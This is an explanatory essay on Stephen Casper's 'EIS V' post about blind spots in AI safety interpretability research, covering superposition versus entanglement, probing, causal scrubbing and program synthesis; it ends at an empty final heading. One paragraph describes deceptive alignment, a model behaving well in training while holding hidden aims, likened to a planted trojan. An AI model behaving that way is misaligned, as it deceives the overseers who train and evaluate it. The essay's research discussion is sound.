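# Stephen Casper's "EIS V": Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research

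## What the post is and what it argues

"EIS V: Blind Spots In AI Safety Interpretability Research" is an essay Stephen Casper published in February 2023 on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to keep advanced AI systems safe. Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes and why it behaves as it does. Casper thinks the people who do this research for AI safety rely on too few methods, give new names to ideas that academics already had, and neglect models whose design makes them easier to understand. He recommends that they read more of the academic literature and borrow from it.

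The essay is the fifth of twelve in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (EIS), to which Casper later added three more. When he wrote the essay, he was a PhD student at MIT, working with Dylan Hadfield-Menell on interpretability and on adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model fail. Daniel Filan, who had worked with Casper when Casper was an intern at UC Berkeley, interviewed him about the sequence a few months after it came out.

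### Features, circuits and probes

Take a network that sorts photographs into categories such as "dog" and "car". It receives the brightness of each pixel as a number and passes these numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. In one common design, a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The result, a, is the neuron's activation for that photograph, and all the activations in a layer together form the layer's representation of the photograph.

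Suppose a neuron activates strongly whenever a curve of a certain orientation appears in its part of the image. The curve is a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents internally. A feature can also be represented by a pattern across many neurons. The curve neuron takes its inputs from neurons that respond to short straight edges, and gives large positive weights to the edges that lie along the curve. Those edge neurons, the curve neuron and the weights between them make up a circuit, a small part of a network said to carry out an identifiable task. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer a network's internal computations, often by finding circuits like this one. Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied a real example of this curve detection in 2020, and Casper, who criticizes this kind of work elsewhere, thinks they left little room for doubt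 about how the circuit operates.

A probe is a cruder tool. The researcher runs photographs with and without curves through the network, records one layer's activations for each, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart from the activations alone. If the classifier succeeds, the layer carries information about curves, but the network may not use it. A failed probe may only mean that the classifier was too simple to find the information. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* raises the further worry that a model might hold separate concepts for cats in biology, cats as pets and cats as a metaphor, so a probe built from one sort of example could miss the others.

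Finding circuits and training probes are both post hoc methods, which researchers use to analyse a model after it has been trained. With intrinsic methods, the researcher designs or trains the model to be easier to understand. For instance, pushing most of its weights to zero would leave the curve neuron with a handful of inputs to examine instead of hundreds. A researcher can use both kinds of method on the same model.

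### The engineer's standard

Casper, who posts as scasper, opened the sequence on 9 February 2023 with *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*. Interpretability was popular by then; he cites a dataset of 5,199 papers on it. Yet he saw "a significant gap between this research and engineering applications", which he took as a sign that the research was not very productive. He sees AI safety as fundamentally an engineering problem. A model can pass a test set and still be flawed, because the test may lack the inputs on which it fails, and the model may even score better for having biases that developers want to remove. Interpretability tools should let people look for such faults without knowing in advance what they are. Casper therefore judges a tool by whether it helps an engineer find and fix problems in a model, even if the help is modest. When a commenter asked about the risk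 of speeding up AI capabilities, he replied that he had in mind "stuff like fairly simple debugging work".

By this standard, a researcher who looks at pictures that excite a neuron and concludes that it detects dogs has only a hypothesis. Showing that the neuron responds more to dogs than to other things is better evidence, though the neuron may still be doing something more complicated. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey that Casper co-wrote, argues that researchers should go further and do something useful with the explanation, such as designing inputs that fool the model, editing the network to get a change they predicted, or reverse engineering the system.

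Casper gave Filan three reasons for pressing the point. First, if very capable AI arrives soon, people will need working tools soon. Second, most interpretability research in AI safety aimed at basic understanding, and he wanted a more even mix. Third, applications show whether a field is making progress, which exploration alone often can't. He accepted that engineers benefit from exploratory work, but noted that people had been promising a lot from the basic science of networks since about 2017 and he had seen no remarkable progress in it.

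Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research commented on the opening post that a lack of useful tools has more than one possible explanation. Researchers might have a clear plan that needs several parts, some of which don't exist yet. Casper found this plausible but didn't know of anyone who had written out such a plan. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, offered as a candidate the work of Anthropic's interpretability team, which was studying superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, because it was an obstacle to understanding circuits in language models. This seems a fair answer for that line of work but less so for the whole field, since Greenblatt suspected that many people were working from a rough sense that interpretability had to help somehow, and worried that this would misdirect effort.

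People still argue over the standard. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, proposes one much like Casper's, which is whether an insight enables concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues instead that researchers who score themselves on practical tasks end up pursuing the score at the expense of understanding, and that they should commit to one goal or the other. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) reports that the number of successes is growing fast, but that outsiders' reactions still range from scepticism to dismissal.

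### The survey behind the post

Much of EIS V rests on *Toward Transparent AI*. Räuker and colleagues reviewed more than 300 works on "inner" interpretability, meaning methods that explain a network's internal parts, and sorted them by the part they explain and by whether they are intrinsic or post hoc. The survey came out in July 2022, and Räuker and colleagues published it in the proceedings of an IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning that took place in the same week as the first EIS post. Its review has 21 subsections:

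| Part explained | Intrinsic | Post hoc | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training that lets weights specialise by task | Masking weights to see which ones a task needs | Weights that hardly matter |
| Neurons | Adding neurons for new tasks | Finding inputs that excite a neuron; synthesising such inputs; disabling or perturbing it; estimating its influence from gradients | Neurons that respond to unrelated features; neurons that hardly matter |
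| Subnetworks | Sparse weights; modular designs | Grouping neurons into modules; circuits | |
| Representations | Models that explain themselves; training on adversarial inputs; separating mixed features | Linking directions in a layer to concepts; probes; comparing networks | |

The remaining subsection covers the internals of transformers, the design behind most language models, and includes both intrinsic and post hoc work.

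Circuits take up one of the survey's 21 subsections. The authors had already stressed this point when they announced the survey in *A survey on over 300 works about interpretability in deep networks*, where they wrote that "Interpretability does not just mean circuits" and called it myopic to focus on circuits too much. The count is a rough measure, since it depends on how the four authors chose to divide the subject, and three of the subsections describe hazards, not methods. The survey also leaves out whole families of work, including methods that treat the model as a black box, so the wider field is more varied than the table shows.

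The survey also contains an early form of EIS V's most technical argument. Räuker and colleagues observed that attempts to reverse engineer networks had succeeded only with small models, simple tasks and meticulous human effort. They suggested automating the work with techniques from program synthesis, the study of how to generate programs automatically.

### The community and its methods

Casper criticises a group he calls "TAISIC", for "the AI safety interpretability community". Its members are researchers who share ties to AI safety organisations, know one another, and discuss their work on the Alignment Forum. In the opening post of the series, he traces the group's interest in interpretability partly to Distill, an online machine learning journal, in 2017, and describes a surge in 2022 as Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center started or expanded such work.

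According to EIS V, much of this community concentrates on circuits, probes, causal scrubbing and mechanistic anomaly detection. Causal scrubbing tests a proposed explanation. If the explanation of the curve neuron is that only certain edges matter to it, the researcher replaces the other activations with ones from different photographs and checks whether the neuron behaves as before. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag when a network works in an unusual way internally, which might reveal a problem even where the output looks normal.

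### The argument in steps

Casper doesn't number his premises, but the argument comes to this:

1. The safety interpretability community is isolated. Its members work in a few closely connected places, on a few methods.
2. Isolation leads them to rename or repeat work that others have already done.
3. Their most influential method, explaining a network by its circuits, depends on a hard problem, writing a program that captures what the network does. Other fields have studied close relatives of that problem long enough to have textbooks on them.
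4. They do little work on intrinsic methods, although these combine well with the post hoc methods they prefer.
5. So they should read more widely, and borrow more of what they find.

The steps do not all depend on one another. Even if the community were well read, circuits research would still face the problem of writing explanatory programs, and intrinsic methods could still be neglected. The charge of renaming needs more support because it includes a claim about causes, and two groups can arrive at the same idea under different names without either being careless. Not every step depends on the engineer's standard, since someone who wants interpretability to be a pure science of networks has just as much reason to avoid repeating old results. The standard matters most to the argument about circuits, where Casper worries that explanations people work out by hand for simple cases will not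 carry over to the failures that engineers need to catch.

Casper wants safety researchers to read more widely so that they avoid repetition, stay relevant to the broader field, find inspiration in past work, and make "less-correlated bets". If nearly everyone pursues circuits and that approach works less well than hoped, the community has few alternatives.

### What Casper leaves out, and what he says elsewhere

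In EIS V, Casper wants particular ideas and results from the academic interpretability literature, but he does not defend the field as a whole and is quite willing to call large areas of it unhelpful. Two posts earlier, he had looked up every paper with "interpretability" in its title at NeurIPS 2021, the largest AI conference. He found four and judged that none tested its method in a way an engineer would find compelling. The survey described the state of interpretability research as "largely unproductive" without exempting universities.

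Casper belongs to the community he is criticizing, and he ends the sequence by saying he is glad to. He thanks Chris Olah and Neel Nanda for discussing the essay with him, though Olah's papers are among its main targets. He later co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In EIS VI, the next post and a harsher one, he calls circuits research valuable and says it has been foundational to his own thinking.

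Readers easily confuse EIS V with the posts around it. In EIS VI, Casper accuses mechanistic interpretability of showing off hand-picked results, studying toy problems, depending on human labour that can't scale, and failing to produce tools that compete with the alternatives. He even says there that automating the search for explanations is the only mechanistic work the community should prioritise. He also asks for that automation in EIS V, but mainly as a reason to learn from the fields that have already attempted it.

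EIS V gives deceptive alignment one paragraph. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because of hidden aims it would pursue in other circumstances. Casper compares this to a trojan, a hidden behaviour planted in a model and set off by a trigger, and leaves the full argument to EIS VIII. There he also recommends a form of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs or internal states chosen to make it misbehave. EIS IX makes the broader case for studying interpretability and adversaries together. EIS V mentions adversarial training only once, in a parenthetical list of intrinsic methods that are simple to implement.

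## Isolation and the renaming of known ideas

Casper's numerical evidence for isolation comes from the survey he co-wrote. He points out in *EIS V* that, besides the single subsection on circuits, only four of the survey's 21 subsections included much work by the safety community. So most kinds of research on the insides of networks were going on elsewhere. Safety researchers may still have known about that research. A small group that had read everything and then specialised would have contributed to as few subsections as a group that had read nothing, and people at a handful of organisations could hardly have contributed to all 21. A better measure would be how often safety researchers cite outsiders who work on the same problem, which Casper checks for only a few papers.

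He also says he has often heard people in the community tell junior researchers to dive into projects and not to focus much on reading. He agrees that nothing replaces project experience, but thinks this advice leaves people with blind spots. Those conversations are hard to check, but some of the community's advice is in writing. Neel Nanda's early guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, asks newcomers to spend at least a third of their time writing code and playing with models, which leaves plenty of time for papers. By 2025, Nanda recommended spending at most a month on the basics, followed by small projects of one to five days, and warned that academics in particular tend to read for months before they write any code. He still wanted people to read between experiments, and his annotated reading list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of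 My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, marks what to skim and what to study closely.

This is milder than what Casper reports hearing. But it matters which papers newcomers read as well as how many, and a list of favourites from mechanistic interpretability may not take them far outside that field. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, point out that popular tutorials and guides often begin their account of research on language models in 2021 or 2022, although academics in natural language processing (NLP) had been publishing analyses since 2016. Until mid-2023, most mechanistic research appeared on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and some members of the alignment community argued against publishing at all, in case it sped up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know the work existed. This is stronger evidence of isolation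 than Casper's count, and it suggests that the isolation ran in both directions, so more reading by mechanistic researchers would have solved only part of the problem.

### Entanglement, polysemanticity and superposition

Casper's longest example of renaming is headed "Polysemanticity and superposition = entanglement". According to Casper, Thorpe described in 1989 how a representation can hold more distinct concepts than it has dimensions, and called this distributed coding. In 2012 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote about the "entanglement" of representations across neurons, which Casper believes was the first use of the word in deep learning. A large literature on disentangling followed. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues studied words with several meanings and described the vectors for these words as being in "superposition".

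In 2017, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote about neurons that detect several unrelated features. In 2020, they called such neurons "polysemantic" and also used the term "superposition". Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published a detailed study of superposition in 2022.

Casper's complaint is mainly about Olah's two papers. He finds that they mention entanglement only once, in the 2020 paper and without a citation, although he thinks the authors knew the literature and that "entanglement" was the more standard term at the time. He grants that Elhage and colleagues discussed earlier work much more thoroughly. He worries that the new terms cut one generation of researchers off from another, though he admits this is partly speculation.

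A small example helps to show whether the words mean the same thing. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and represents two features, fur and wheels. Fur produces the activations (0.71, 0.71) and wheels produce (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so each neuron is polysemantic and the representation is entangled. But the two directions are at right angles, and a rotation of 45 degrees separates them. If h₁ and h₂ are the activations, then

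fur = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and wheels = (h₂ − h₁)/√2

Now add a third feature, text, and space the three directions 120 degrees apart:

fur = (1, 0), wheels = (−0.5, 0.87), text = (−0.5, −0.87)

A feature's reading is the sum of the layer's activations, each multiplied by the matching number in that feature's direction. If the photograph contains only fur, the reading for fur is 1, but the readings for wheels and text are both −0.5 instead of 0. Each pair of features interferes in this way, in an arrangement called superposition. Rotation can't remove the interference, because it doesn't change the angles between the directions, and a plane has room for only two directions at right angles.

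A network can live with the interference if features seldom occur together. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, set out the small model that Elhage and colleagues used to study this. It squeezes a list of feature values x into a shorter list h and then tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. Let the columns of W be the three directions above, and let b be 0. If only fur is present, the model correctly returns (1, 0, 0), because ReLU removes the two readings of −0.5. If fur and wheels are both present, it returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is half their proper strength. If all three features are present, they cancel and the model returns (0, 0, 0).

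So the equals sign in Casper's heading is too strong. Polysemanticity is close to entanglement as it appears in a single neuron, but superposition is only one possible cause of it. Bereska and Gavves list two more: feature directions that are at right angles but don't line up with the neurons, as in the first example, and noise during training, which can lead a network to spread one feature redundantly over several neurons. How to undo the mixing depends on the cause. A rotation is enough in the first example, but with superposition the researcher has to find more directions than there are neurons. Sparse autoencoders are built for this purpose. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set.

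Casper's broader point, that superposition was less novel than it looked, is better supported. Besides entanglement, he cites Arora's word vectors and Thorpe's work on distributed coding, which does concern representing more concepts than there are dimensions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier source, crediting Smolensky in 1986 with the point that a network's concepts need not line up with its neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, describes sparse autoencoders as built directly on decades of work in sparse coding and dictionary learning, and cites papers going back to 1996. Someone who wanted to deal with superposition in 2020 would probably have learned more from that work than from the disentanglement papers Casper recommends.

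### Later evidence on neurons

In late 2026 several researchers questioned whether neurons are as polysemantic as both literatures had supposed. One was Nick Cammarata, who helped write the 2020 paper that Casper criticises. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and his colleagues misread their main example of superposition. In the image model InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons would recover it. He now says that none do. He blames the model's confusing late layers on problems with its architecture, and says weak tools made them look worse. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

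Cammarata and his colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire also examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model. They counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". They estimate that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. The team does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Cammarata warns that the exact figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

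Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view by studying what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate this neuron would call it polysemantic, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. The work, part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, does not establish how often a neuron fires on unrelated inputs.

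Even if each neuron in a large model has one job, the neurons aren't necessarily easy to understand together. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call neurons sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. In one model, they kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the parts they tested, and the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in loss. Within each of the four families of standard models, larger models needed more neurons for each token, or piece of text, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

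Counting poles does not rule out superposition either. In the example with three features, the first neuron's positive pole responds only to fur, the second neuron's positive pole only to wheels, and the second neuron's negative pole only to text. Three of the four poles each respond to a single feature, but the layer is still in superposition. Cammarata's argument against superposition therefore depends more on his new reading of the circuits than on the 90% figure.

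This gives Casper some support. If ordinary faults in an architecture caused much of the trouble, a new word may have encouraged people to see a new principle at work. But interpretability researchers, including an author of the original paper, are correcting the mistake after re-examining the neurons. Reading more about entanglement might not have helped them find it sooner.

### Contrast consistent search

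Casper's other example of renaming is smaller. In 2022 Burns and colleagues introduced contrast consistent search, a way to find out from a language model's activations whether a statement is true, without telling the probe any of the answers. The researcher takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether Paris is the capital of France, and writes it out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The model processes both versions, and a probe turns each set of activations into a probability that the statement is true: p⁺ for the "yes" version and p⁻ for the "no" version. Training adjusts the probe to make this loss small, averaged over many pairs:

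(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one statement is true. The second term stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

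The top two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers, so the researcher still has to work out which end of the scale means "true".

Burns and colleagues called their method unsupervised because nobody labels the answers. Casper thinks "self-supervised" is more accurate, since the probe learns from how the researcher builds the pairs, each with one true and one false statement. He would call the method contrastive probing. Burns and colleagues do call their classifier a probe, but he says they don't engage with the literature on probing, where others had already trained probes without supervision. He calls these objections nitpicks, which seems right. He doesn't suggest that anyone had used this loss before.

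However, his name for the method has a better emphasis. Consistency alone can't identify truth, because any property that holds for exactly one statement in each pair can bring the loss to 0. One such property is containing the word "yes", which is why Burns and colleagues normalise the "yes" and "no" activations separately before training. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2023 that arbitrary features can satisfy the loss. Scott Emmons found the same year that a standard statistical method, applied to the differences between paired activations, did almost as well as the original probe. The contrast between the two statements seems to account for most of the performance. Bereska and Gavves take a word from each side and classify the method as an "unsupervised contrastive" probe.

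### The replies and the case for reinvention

Several commenters on EIS V agreed with Casper and offered more examples. One suggested that causal scrubbing might duplicate academic work on causal abstraction. Another complained that the forum's knowledge of causality had not advanced past a 2008 textbook. When asked where academics had anticipated finite factored sets, an approach to causality that people on the forum were discussing, this commenter replied that the two groups had different theories but were asking the same question, and that people who don't know how hundreds of others have tried to answer it probably won't add much. Much of Casper's own case similarly shows that people inside and outside the community studied the same problem, which is a weaker claim than that they did the same work.

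One reader strongly downvoted the post because they considered reframing and reinventing ideas valuable, and linked to an essay defending the practice. Casper replied that he had "no arguments with the existence of productive reframing" but didn't think it was reliably good. He said that in the case of superposition, it had created harmful confusion and insularity.

One commenter wrote that groups often work on the same topic under different names, which is normal and becomes a problem only when isolation causes confusion or waste. The commenter thought Casper's evidence fitted the harmless case just as well, since academics constantly complain about missing citations and nobody can engage with everything in a large, messy literature. The commenter added that starting from scratch can itself help a field progress. To show that isolation had caused a problem, the commenter argued, Casper would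 have to point to work presented as new that already existed in a specific older paper, or to a real case of needless confusion.

Casper said the difference in terms had confused him and limited his own work. He also said the disentanglement literature had produced valuable methods for making models easier to understand, while the safety community had not. The missing citations bothered him less than the research that followed, which he considered redundant. But he named no older paper with the same experiments as Olah's or Elhage's, so the commenter has the stronger case on whether work was repeated. Casper's point about terminology doesn't depend on duplicated experiments. People who search for "superposition" can miss a useful method published under the term "entanglement", even if every experiment on both sides is original.

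### Two communities under one name

Saphra and Wiegreffe supply some of the specific cases that Casper didn't. In their account, Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. In research on images this was a new approach. In 2021 the researchers around Olah turned to language models, where NLP academics had been pursuing similar goals with similar methods for years. After that people used "mechanistic" in four senses:

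1. Research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network that lead from input to output.
2. Any research that describes a model's internals.
3. Any research by the community that grew up around Olah's work and AI safety.
4. Any interpretability research, especially on language models.

In the third sense, "mechanistic" describes the people who wrote a paper and gives little information about their methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe illustrate the confusion with activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see what changes. In a popular 2022 guide, Nanda classed the technique as mechanistic but put the paper he credited with the technique outside the field. Two other groups had already applied activation patching to neural networks in 2020.

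Probes are a more serious example. By 2019, NLP researchers had learned that a badly designed probe could seem to extract more information from random vectors than from a trained model's representations, and they developed baselines and causal tests in response. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that newer work with probes and sparse autoencoders is open to many of the same criticisms. They quote the NLP researcher Jacob Andreas, who joked in 2023 about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, another NLP researcher, complained that one paper left out about five years of work, including direct precedents and improved baselines. Such omissions matter because readers can't tell whether a method is an advance if a paper compares it with the wrong baselines.

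Saphra and Wiegreffe write from the academic side, and some of their evidence is irritated social media posts. But they are fair to the newcomers, crediting them with the interpretability field's new popularity. They also credit them with going beyond earlier studies of single attention heads to explain how pairs of heads work together. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between words. Saphra and Wiegreffe also give unflattering reasons why academics began to call their own work mechanistic, including grants, students and free pizza.

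The two groups have since moved closer together; for example, Casper later wrote a paper with researchers from the labs. In August 2025 Goodfire and Anthropic invited academic and industry researchers to a meeting on the next five years of interpretability, and Potts wrote his essay on sceptics for it. Bereska and Gavves had already used the older vocabulary in their review of the mechanistic literature, where they defined a feature as something one can't disentangle into simpler factors.

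By November 2026, a survey by Barez and colleagues described NLP and computer vision as once separate lines of research that had increasingly converged under the term "mechanistic interpretability". The survey counts much older work as part of the term's history, including studies from the 1990s that extracted simple state machines from neural networks. Saphra and Bengio are both coauthors. Casper credits Bengio's 2012 paper with introducing "entanglement" to deep learning, but the survey's section headings use "polysemanticity" and "superposition".

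## Explaining a network as a problem of writing programs

Circuits researchers propose an explanation of what part of a network does, test it, and revise it if the test fails. Casper argues in EIS V that the testing may not be that difficult, but that proposing a good explanation is hard because it amounts to writing a program that matches the network. The explanation has to state what the network computes, in what order, and how the results combine.

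Explaining a network resembles programming problems that computer scientists already knew were hard. Working from examples of a network's inputs and outputs is like program synthesis or program induction, which infer a program from examples. Working from the network's structure is closer to translating between programming languages. Casper wrote that synthesis and induction fail on large problems, and that programmers could only partly automate translation between Python and Java, even though people can read both. He expected networks to be harder still because nobody can read their weights that way.

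Casper argues that circuits researchers succeeded by choosing processes so simple that a person could write the program by hand. He doubts that this prepares anyone for the real problem, since deep learning is the wrong tool for a task that people can easily program. If an advanced system learns unexpected, harmful behaviour, he thinks the circuitry will probably be more complicated. He concludes that mechanistic interpretability can become very practical only if researchers automate the generation of explanations. He points them to academic methods that extract decision trees from networks or distil networks into programs, though he admits that these haven't scaled well either.

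Casper's point about deep learning proves less than he wants. A task can be far too hard to program by hand even when many of its parts are easy. For example, a person can describe the curve detector inside a good image classifier, though nobody could write the whole classifier by hand.

### How large the search is

Suppose a programming language has ten basic instructions. There are 10⁵, or 100,000, programs that are five instructions long, and 10²⁰ that are twenty long. A computer that tests a million programs a second would get through the short ones in a tenth of a second, but the long ones would take about three million years. A mechanistic explanation also has to identify the method the network uses, as well as match its outputs, because two programs can sort every list correctly by different methods.

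But a researcher with access to the activations doesn't have to guess the whole program at once. If they could check each of the twenty steps separately, they would have to test at most 10 × 20 = 200 candidates. Networks don't come neatly divided into steps, and superposition makes the intermediate quantities hard to pick out, so researchers don't get the full benefit. Still, the huge number of possible programs is an argument against blind search, which circuits researchers don't do.

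One commenter found it "possible but far from obvious" that mechanistic interpretability requires program synthesis, and thought it much too strong to call this a case of reinvention. Casper's heading now says that it requires "something much like" program synthesis, which is weaker than the claim the commenter quoted. Others objected that researchers in the community already compared their work to reverse engineering compiled code. This counts against Casper's remark that he knew of nobody in the community who had made the connection, though having an analogy is different from using another field's methods. They also objected that any explanation could be called a program, which seems right. An engineer could write an explanation of why a bridge collapsed as a program, but would not need program synthesis to find that explanation. Casper's argument therefore also needs the claim that the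 explanations that matter for safety will be long and hard to break into parts.

### The dispute over toy problems

The same commenter pointed out that solving toy problems has often led scientists to theories that help with real ones. Casper had "no qualms" with this, but doubted it would happen here for two reasons. First, a person supplies the program in the toy cases, and that is the step that becomes hard later. Nobody would expect to advance program synthesis by having people write simple algorithms for search or modular addition. Second, he repeated his usual complaint that circuits research had shown no clear trend towards competitive engineering.

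In EIS VI, Casper also worries that researchers had ended up with tasks on which their methods happened to work, because the papers he discusses there didn't explain their choice of tasks and none of the tasks seemed especially relevant to safety. A commenter on that post thought full automation was too high a bar. They wanted the human labour to grow much more slowly than the network, for instance with the logarithm of its size. Going from a million weights to a billion would then take only 50% more labour. This seems a better target than Casper's, because it lets people do the parts they are good at.

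Casper's description of the successes is still reasonably accurate. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most of the field's successful explanations still come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs.

### Causal scrubbing and its limits

Casper is optimistic about testing explanations largely because of causal scrubbing. For example, a network might receive three digits and return the sum of the first two. A researcher proposes that one neuron carries this sum and that the third digit doesn't matter. For the input (3, 4, 9), the neuron should represent 7. The researcher replaces its activation with the one from (5, 2, 1), whose first two digits also add up to 7. If the explanation is right, the network still returns 7. If the third digit affects the neuron, some of these swaps will change the answer.

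The test can expose a false explanation but not supply a good one. A claim that says only that every digit matters in some unknown way permits no swaps, so it passes automatically. Casper similarly says that vague explanations will keep causal scrubbing from being precise, although they might be good enough for flagging unusual behaviour.

Casper was more worried about a shortcut some researchers had tried, which was to generate explanations by searching for parts of a network that they could scrub away without harming performance on a task. He considers this a form of network compression, and cites a 2020 paper by Ramanujan and colleagues to show the danger. They started with networks of random weights and, by pruning alone, without training those weights, obtained subnetworks that performed a task. This is plausible because a network contains so many subnetworks. Even 20 weights, each either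 kept or removed, give 2²⁰ subnetworks, more than a million, and real networks have vastly more.

Casper originally wrote that one should not expect such a subnetwork to generalise. When a commenter asked why not, he conceded that it might. He had meant that a subnetwork that seems to do something in isolation need not do it inside the full network. This point is stronger because it doesn't depend on generalisation. The full random network couldn't do the task, so a subnetwork that can do it doesn't explain how the full network behaves.

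Barez and colleagues describe a common standard that can guard against this. A circuit should be sufficient, meaning the behaviour survives when only the circuit is active, and necessary, meaning the behaviour suffers when the circuit is disabled. They also recommend comparing the circuit with random sets of components of the same size. Ramanujan's subnetworks would pass only the sufficiency test. But necessity is often hard to show even for a real circuit, because a network may have several redundant ways of producing the same behaviour.

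The commenter who suspected that causal scrubbing duplicated academic work was thinking of research on causal abstraction by Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts. They test whether a simple, high-level model has the same causal structure as a network, using interchange interventions. In the example with three digits, the researcher would put in the neuron's activation from (6, 6, 1) and check that the answer changes from 7 to 12. Causal scrubbing uses swaps that should leave the network's behaviour unchanged, while an interchange intervention can also check that the behaviour changes as predicted. One of the researchers behind causal scrubbing replied that they had known about this work, considered it different, and left it uncited by oversight. So the omission didn't come from ignorance of the literature, but the original write-up still failed to point readers to a closely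 related method.

### Casper's two challenges

In EIS VII, Casper gave mechanistic researchers two tasks they had not chosen. For each, he labelled data with a secret program, trained a small network on the labels, and asked people to recover the program from the network. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn, who did much of their work at a hackathon, answered both by the end of May 2023.

The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. Casper had picked one image of a "1" and measured how far every other image was from it, adding up the differences between pixels. Images very near or very far got the label 1, and those in between got 0. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) found that 48 neurons in a layer of 200 detected similarity to the "1", 31 detected similarity to its negative, and 121 did nothing. If either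 of the first two groups responded strongly, the network chose class 1.

They described the labelling rule differently from Casper, using products of pixels instead of distances. If x is an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, and c is the chosen "1" with every pixel either 0 or 1, then

Σ|xᵢ − cᵢ| = Σcᵢ − 2Σxᵢ(cᵢ − ½)

The left side is Casper's distance and the last sum is their measure of similarity, so when one is middling, the other is too. They had found a different program for nearly the same function. They then applied causal scrubbing to all 200 neurons at once, and 93–94% of the network's labels stayed the same. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (June 2023), Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability and for causal scrubbing. But he regretted giving the image as a hint, because it let someone else find the rule just by playing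 with the model.

The second network was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of whole numbers, x and y, into two classes. Casper's program computed a score for each pair. It added 3 if x² was less than 200√y, subtracted 2 if y² was less than 600√x, added the remainder when the whole part of x^1.5 is divided by 8, and subtracted 5. After one more adjustment for some low scores, it returned 0 if the total was negative and 1 otherwise. For x = 10 and y = 50, the score is 3 + 7 − 5 = 5, so the label is 1.

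The network labelled 97% of unseen pairs correctly, but Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued that it had not learned this program and that recovering the program would be intractable. The network seemed to label each pair by interpolating from nearby ones, and its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent x and y at the input, were almost entirely responsible for the labels. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk". He had not expected anyone to solve the challenges so well or so soon.

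The first result counts against Casper's pessimism about human researchers, though he stressed that both problems were toys. The second led him to argue that carefully selected examples had given people the false idea that networks run neat algorithms. This is also a problem for the remedy in EIS V. If a network interpolates between remembered examples, even a perfect program synthesiser will find no short program that matches it. A giant table of answers would count as a program, but reading it would explain little about the network.

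Researchers still set such puzzles. In 2026, Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* included a small network that counts the distinct symbols in a list of ten.

### Automating the explanations

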